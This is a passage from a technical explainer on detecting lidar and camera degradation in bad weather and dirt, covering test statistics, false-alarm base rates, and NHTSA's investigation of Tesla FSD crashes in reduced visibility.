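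However, the real and simulated data come from different drives, which may explain much of the gap. The lidar model scored exactly 33.2 in several unrelated simulations, including snow and bright light, so this is probably its score on the unaltered recordings. It scored 54.1 in real light snow, which is unlikely to improve lidar detection, so the snowy drives were probably easier in other ways. A fairer test would record the same route in clear weather and in fog, then add simulated fog to the clear recording. Wang and colleagues did not test rain or mud, so their results provide little evidence about either.

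Some evidence suggests that simulation is improving. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines a physical model of rain and snow with a learned one. The distribution of its simulated lidar intensities closely matched that of real ones, and adding the simulated data improved object detection. But a monitor could still miss more degradation in real data than in simulated data, even when the two match well on average.

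AI models can now generate lidar data from a written description of the weather. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) describes a test that changed only the weather description of one highway scene. Rain reduced the share of valid lidar returns from 59% to 43% and left gaps in the road surface, while fog removed returns beyond 50 m. These effects are plausible, but "fog" does not specify a visibility, so an engineer cannot use it to set the lidar's range to just under 105 m.

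For now, corrupting sensor data in software is most useful for finding a monitor's weaknesses and comparing its versions. Measuring the final miss rate requires tests with real dirt and weather.

### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor with good error rates can still be wrong most times it raises an alarm, because degradation is rare. Suppose a lidar is degraded 1% of the time, and its monitor catches 95% of the degradation and raises a false alarm in 2% of healthy cases. Out of 10,000 checks:

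- 100 take place while the lidar is degraded, and the monitor raises 95 correct alarms.
- 9,900 take place while it is healthy, and the monitor raises 198 false alarms.

Only 95 of the 293 alarms are correct, or 32%. The result depends heavily on how common degradation is:

| Share of checks with degradation | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 1% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

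If half the recordings in a test are degraded, the alarms will look far more trustworthy than they would be on the road, where degradation is less common. Engineers should measure the miss and false-alarm rates, then combine them with an estimate of how common degradation is in normal driving.

An alarm that is correct 32% of the time may be good enough to trigger washing the sensor cover, but not stopping in a motorway lane. To make 90% of alarms correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%.

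A false-alarm rate should also be stated per unit of time. A 2% rate means about 700 false alarms per hour of driving without degradation if the monitor makes a separate decision on each of ten scans a second, but about one per hour if it decides once a minute.

### How many events a test needs

Finding no misses in a small test is weak evidence that a monitor rarely misses degradation. If a monitor misses 1% of events, the chance that it catches n independent events in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. A test therefore needs at least 299 independent events without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. If the monitor misses one event, the test needs at least 473.

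A monitor that only just meets the requirement will probably fail such a test. With a true miss rate of 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of detecting all 299 events. The developer needs a much better monitor or a much larger test.

In the tunnel-smoke experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues, the detector switched to radar in both smoke runs. By the same calculation, this result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 78%.

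Consecutive frames do not count as independent events. A splash that stays on the cover for 30 seconds produces 300 scans at ten per second, but they all show the same water on the same sensor. If the monitor misses the splash in one scan, it will probably miss it in the next. A common formula for the effective number of independent results is:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of frames, m is the number of frames per event, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same event. For one event with 300 frames and a correlation of 0.9, the effective number of frames is 1.1.

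The revised WoodScape test set by Beránek and colleagues has 497 images, but they come in short sequences and show only about 65 scenes. If a monitor missed nothing in this set, treating every image as independent would suggest a miss rate below 0.6%. Counting scenes instead of images raises that upper limit to about 4.5%.

Separate scenes can also share a cause of failure. Driving 300 routes with the same dirty sensor cover tests many surroundings but only one pattern of dirt. Engineers should vary the dirt, weather, place and vehicle in a mix that resembles normal driving. Otherwise, the 1% limit applies only to the conditions in the test.

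### How a test can give misleadingly good results

Engineers should choose a monitor's threshold using data separate from the test recordings and leave it unchanged during the test. If they tune it on the test recordings, the score partly reflects how well the threshold fits those recordings. The test should also include new places and new dirt, because the simple classifier that Jati and colleagues tested did well in one car park but failed in an underground passage.

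Weather labels can turn correct reports into errors. Suppose the example car again needs a range of 105 m:

| Situation | Actual range | Correct report | What a weather label implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rain, clean cover | 130 m | sufficient | degraded |
| Sunshine, dried mud on the cover | 60 m | degraded | sufficient |

A monitor that recognised rain perfectly would get full marks from the weather labels and be wrong in both cases.

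Testing only severe cases doesn't show how late the alarm comes when dirt builds up slowly. Suppose the share of light that passes through the cover falls steadily from 100% to 60% over 100 minutes. In clear air, the example car's range drops below 105 m after 75 minutes, when the cover lets through 70% of the light. If the monitor raises an alarm only at 65%, the alarm comes 12.5 minutes later. At 30 m/s, the car travels 22.5 km in that time with too little range to stop safely.

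If the same test started with a cover that passes only 40% of the light, the monitor could raise the alarm at once and appear to have no delay. A monitor that keeps updating its baseline for a clean cover might do equally well in that test but never react to dirt that builds up slowly. To reveal this failure, engineers need to start with a clean cover and add dirt in small steps, with enough driving between steps for the monitor to update its baseline.

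## What the record of deployed vehicles shows

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system can detect when poor visibility has degraded the car's cameras. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. The cars use cameras but no lidar, so the case is direct evidence about undetected degradation only for cameras, though it may be indirectly relevant to lidar.

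### From four crashes to nine

In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, after four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) estimates that 2.4 million cars had the system and describes the problem broadly, as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

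By March 2026, the agency had narrowed the problem to the degradation monitor. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation, describes a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. The number of crashes had risen to nine, one of them fatal. NHTSA learned of seven from the media or from reports that manufacturers must file under a standing federal order, and of the other two from Tesla.

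The agency then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related. An engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months and is the last step before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. On that schedule, this one would end around September 2027.

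| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Tesla starts to drop radar and introduces a degradation detection system |
| 28 November 2023 | The fatal crash occurs |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports that crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts developing an update to the detection system |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens the preliminary evaluation |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis |
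| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 further requests for information |

The dates in June 2024 suggest that reporting the crash prompted the update. NHTSA asked Tesla for its reason in the July letter but has not published an answer.

### Missed conditions and late alerts

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. The two failures need different remedies, and the agency's summaries don't give the number of crashes that involved each.

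In further crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Electrek applies this finding to all the crashes, but NHTSA's wording seems to cover only the further ones. The difference between losing a vehicle and never detecting it matters to a designer because a monitor can treat the sudden loss of a tracked car, say 60 m ahead, as a sign of degradation, but has no such sign if the software never detected the car.

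The summaries also don't give a number of seconds for "immediately before". A driver of the example car who takes 1.5 s to react and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 135 m to stop from 30 m/s. At 30 m/s the car covers that distance in 4.5 s, so braking alone can't prevent a collision with a stationary vehicle if the warning comes any later than that. If the vehicle ahead is moving at 20 m/s, the limit is 2.5 s.

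An alert is less necessary for fog, which an attentive driver can see, than for dirt or condensation on a camera, which the driver may have no way of seeing. FSD requires the driver to watch the road at all times, but NHTSA suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

### What Tesla's update might have changed

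Tesla told NHTSA that its update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, so even if it had prevented all three, six would remain.

The one-in-three figure estimates the share of the older system's failures that the update might change. It is not a detection rate, because all nine crashes happened with the older system, and the sample therefore leaves out every case that the older system handled well and the update would too. With only nine crashes, the estimate is very uncertain. If they were a random sample of such failures, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 70%.

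NHTSA is concerned about both the original system and the updated one. In March 2026, the agency still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

Tesla also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests that the software uses the image sensor's raw readings, which can preserve detail that later processing would clip. Raw readings would not help where the pixel itself is saturated, or restore the contrast that fog removes. NHTSA has asked for a technical description, the test results and a list of the cars that have the capability.

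### What NHTSA asked in July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) is useful to anyone designing a degradation monitor, because it shows what a regulator may want to know after a crash. These are the requests that bear most directly on the monitor:

| Request | What Tesla has to provide | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | time from a condition coming into view to its recognition, and from there to the alert; time from alert to disengagement | where the delay arises |
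| 7 | conditions that the system cannot recognise | known gaps |
| 8 | greatest distances for detecting and classifying objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare | how much range each condition costs |
| 9 | alerts before each crash, time since the last one, speed at impact | whether the driver had time to act |
| 13 | the conditions and confidence threshold that trigger each alert | how much degradation goes unreported |
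| 15 | correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences | the monitor's error rates |
| 16 | changes made to reduce false braking, and their side effects | whether fewer false alarms led to more misses |

Asking for each delay separately makes it clear which one to shorten. Suppose the example car takes 3 s to recognise fog and another 1 s to alert the driver, who needs 1.5 s to react. The car travels 165 m before it starts to brake. Recognising the fog in 1 s would save 60 m. Changing the alert could save at most 30 m, unless the change also made the driver react faster.

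Some of the requests allow misleading answers. Request 8 does not specify a target object or a detection probability, so very different distances could all be correct answers. It also omits airborne dust, although dust is one of the conditions in the investigation.

In Request 9, NHTSA asks for the time since the last alert, not the first. If an alert repeats every two seconds, the last one will come shortly before the crash, even if the first gave the driver plenty of warning. NHTSA also requested vehicle logs and videos, which could show when the first alert came.

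The error counts in request 15 cover two detectors that Tesla calls the Legacy Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker. NHTSA also asks how many examples in the training and test data show fog, glare or dust. It needs that number to interpret the counts, because the share of alarms that are correct depends on how common degradation is in the data. The letter does not specify whether Tesla should count frames or separate events, and the choice could greatly change how large the test appears.

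The investigation focuses on reduced visibility, which NHTSA defines as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear. NHTSA notes that wipers may clear general rain and headlights may overcome darkness. Dirt on a camera therefore gets little attention, although one request covers a December 2024 update to camera cleaning. Electrek reports that condensation can form between a Tesla camera's lens and its outer cover, where no wiper can reach it, and that the system sometimes fails to detect it, but gives no figures for how often this happens.

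### A quieter alert and fewer false alarms

In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene.

A chime can alert a driver who is looking away from the display. Without a chime, the alert works only if the driver notices the message, which the drivers who most need the alert may be least likely to do.

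There can be good reasons to make an alert quieter. When degradation is rare, most alarms can be false, and drivers may learn to ignore them. A designer might therefore keep the chime for severe degradation and use a silent message for mild cases. Tesla's reasons are not public. Timing matters more than the colour or the chime, since a loud red alert half a second before impact would not have helped either.

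Braking involves the same trade-off. On the day NHTSA sent the July letter, it closed a separate investigation, begun in 2022, into unexpected braking by 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). This fits the motorway findings of Oboril and colleagues on brief false alarms, but it is much weaker evidence about a monitor that would stop the car in a traffic lane.

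### The radar question

One of the July requests concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that the company gave NHTSA earlier in the investigation. The agency considers it relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone, and has asked for the related messages, test records and safety assessments.

Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) concludes that the document almost certainly contains an analysis in which radar detects what cameras miss. This is a guess based on the document's title, and the contents are not public.

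The same Electrek article quotes private messages in which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, explained why the company removed radar. Musk accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but wrote that no such radar existed at the time and that ordinary radar added more noise than information. The article disputes that high-resolution radar was unavailable.

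Musk's argument about noise is partly right, because ordinary radar can confuse a stopped car with a bridge or guardrail. But a noisy sensor makes the combined estimate worse mainly when the software gives it too much weight. In the earlier spray example, the less accurate of two sensors still improved the result slightly once the software used the right error for each. Software can also use radar to check the cameras without including it in the estimate. If radar tracks a moving car ahead and the cameras show nothing there, the cameras may be degraded. A car without radar or lidar has to detect that degradation from the images themselves.

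### Tesla's answers

Tesla has answered earlier questions in the investigation, but largely in confidence. After NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), the company asked the agency to keep the marked parts of its response secret "in perpetuity". Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) argues that competitors could use the company's explanations of how FSD works in reduced visibility and its analysis of the system's effectiveness. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that Tesla requested confidentiality for the whole of a later response, from the summer of 2025, so there is no public version.

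Tesla's answers to the July 2026 letter were due on 12 August. A week earlier, the company asked for six more weeks on eight of the 24 requests. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extends the deadline for those eight to 23 September. They include the requests about the alerts before each crash, the alert thresholds, the radar document and the changes to false braking. The requests about delays, detection distances, error counts and the missing chime were still due in August. As of early December 2026, neither Tesla's answers nor a decision by NHTSA appears to be public, so outsiders cannot check the estimate of three crashes in nine.

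Tesla's public statements express much more confidence in the system than the crash record justifies. The July letter lists 15 of these statements and asks whether each one matches what the system can do. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla also says in a footnote on its website that the driver must actively supervise. A car may well be able to follow its lane in a whiteout, but that does not show it would detect a stopped vehicle in time.

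### What version 15 adds

Tesla began rolling out version 15 of FSD on 21 November 2026. The release notes mention better detection of standing water and more natural speed control in bad weather (纯电星球News, 2026, *特斯拉FSD v15开始推送，安全关键场景处理能力提升25倍*). Tesla also reports a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical driver interventions. It has not published the underlying data (Faisal, 2026, *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*).

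Even if the figure is right, it does not show that the degradation monitor has improved. A 25-fold reduction leaves four of every 100 earlier interventions. If fog and glare caused four of the original 100, the new version could achieve that reduction by eliminating the other 96, without performing any better in fog or glare.

The new version also has a display called Reality View, on which the software draws the surroundings. *特斯拉FSD V15再现神操作，能看穿浓雾，还原路况？* (极果, 2026) reports that the display showed a clear road while an owner drove in dense fog. According to the article, the software estimates visibility in each small part of the camera image, extracts what it can from behind the fog and generates a picture without it. It can also fill in areas that a blocked camera cannot see. 极果 warns drivers not to watch the display instead of the road, because the picture lags slightly.

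If that account is accurate, the display could hide degradation from the driver. If the software missed a dark car ahead that differed from the fog by only two brightness levels, the generated picture would show an empty road in good visibility, which is more misleading than the grey camera image. But the visibility estimates the article describes amount to a reliability map. The display could use them to warn the driver, for instance by leaving the road blank beyond the distance at which the cameras can detect a car.

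### What crash reports leave out

The nine crashes are probably an undercount. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labels prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Severe crashes can also be missed because, as Senator Markey's office pointed out in a letter, Tesla's automated reporting receives nothing when a crash disables the car's data link.

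Crashes involving silent degradation are especially easy to miss. Under the July letter, a crash counts if the car detected reduced visibility, if someone identified it afterwards or if a consumer alleged it. If the car's monitor fails to detect it, the crash enters the record only if a person recognises the cause. NHTSA lists no consumer complaints for the engineering analysis, and drivers are unlikely to complain about degradation they never noticed.

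Public reports can also leave out the circumstances of a crash. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, describes a fatal crash where Tesla's data confirm that driver assistance was on, but other information is redacted.

Near misses do not appear at all. If the cameras fail in fog and the driver brakes in time, there is no crash to report. Suppose cars with FSD engaged enter dense fog or strong glare a million times:

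| Conditions the monitor misses | Misses that end in a crash | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

The second monitor is ten times worse, but its drivers are more attentive or luckier, so the crash count is the same. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would let it calculate crashes per mile. It has not asked for mileage in fog or glare, so it cannot calculate the relevant rate, which is crashes per mile in those conditions.

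Operating limits cause a similar problem for vehicles with lidar. If a robotaxi operator parks its fleet in heavy rain, or a mine stops its automated trucks in thick dust, a low crash count is weak evidence that the vehicles' degradation monitors work. The dump-truck test by Otsuki and colleagues does not show how often a working fleet meets thick dust or how often its software detects it.

Crashes involving degraded lidar data may also be harder to reconstruct, because a saved point cloud does not show why a direction is empty, whereas a saved camera image shows glare or fog. To find the cause, an investigator would need the vehicle to have stored the raw signal strength, the reflection from the lidar's cover and the range the monitor was reporting at the time. The vehicle would need to save these data after hard braking and driver takeovers as well as crashes, so that the record includes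 cases in which someone reacted in time.
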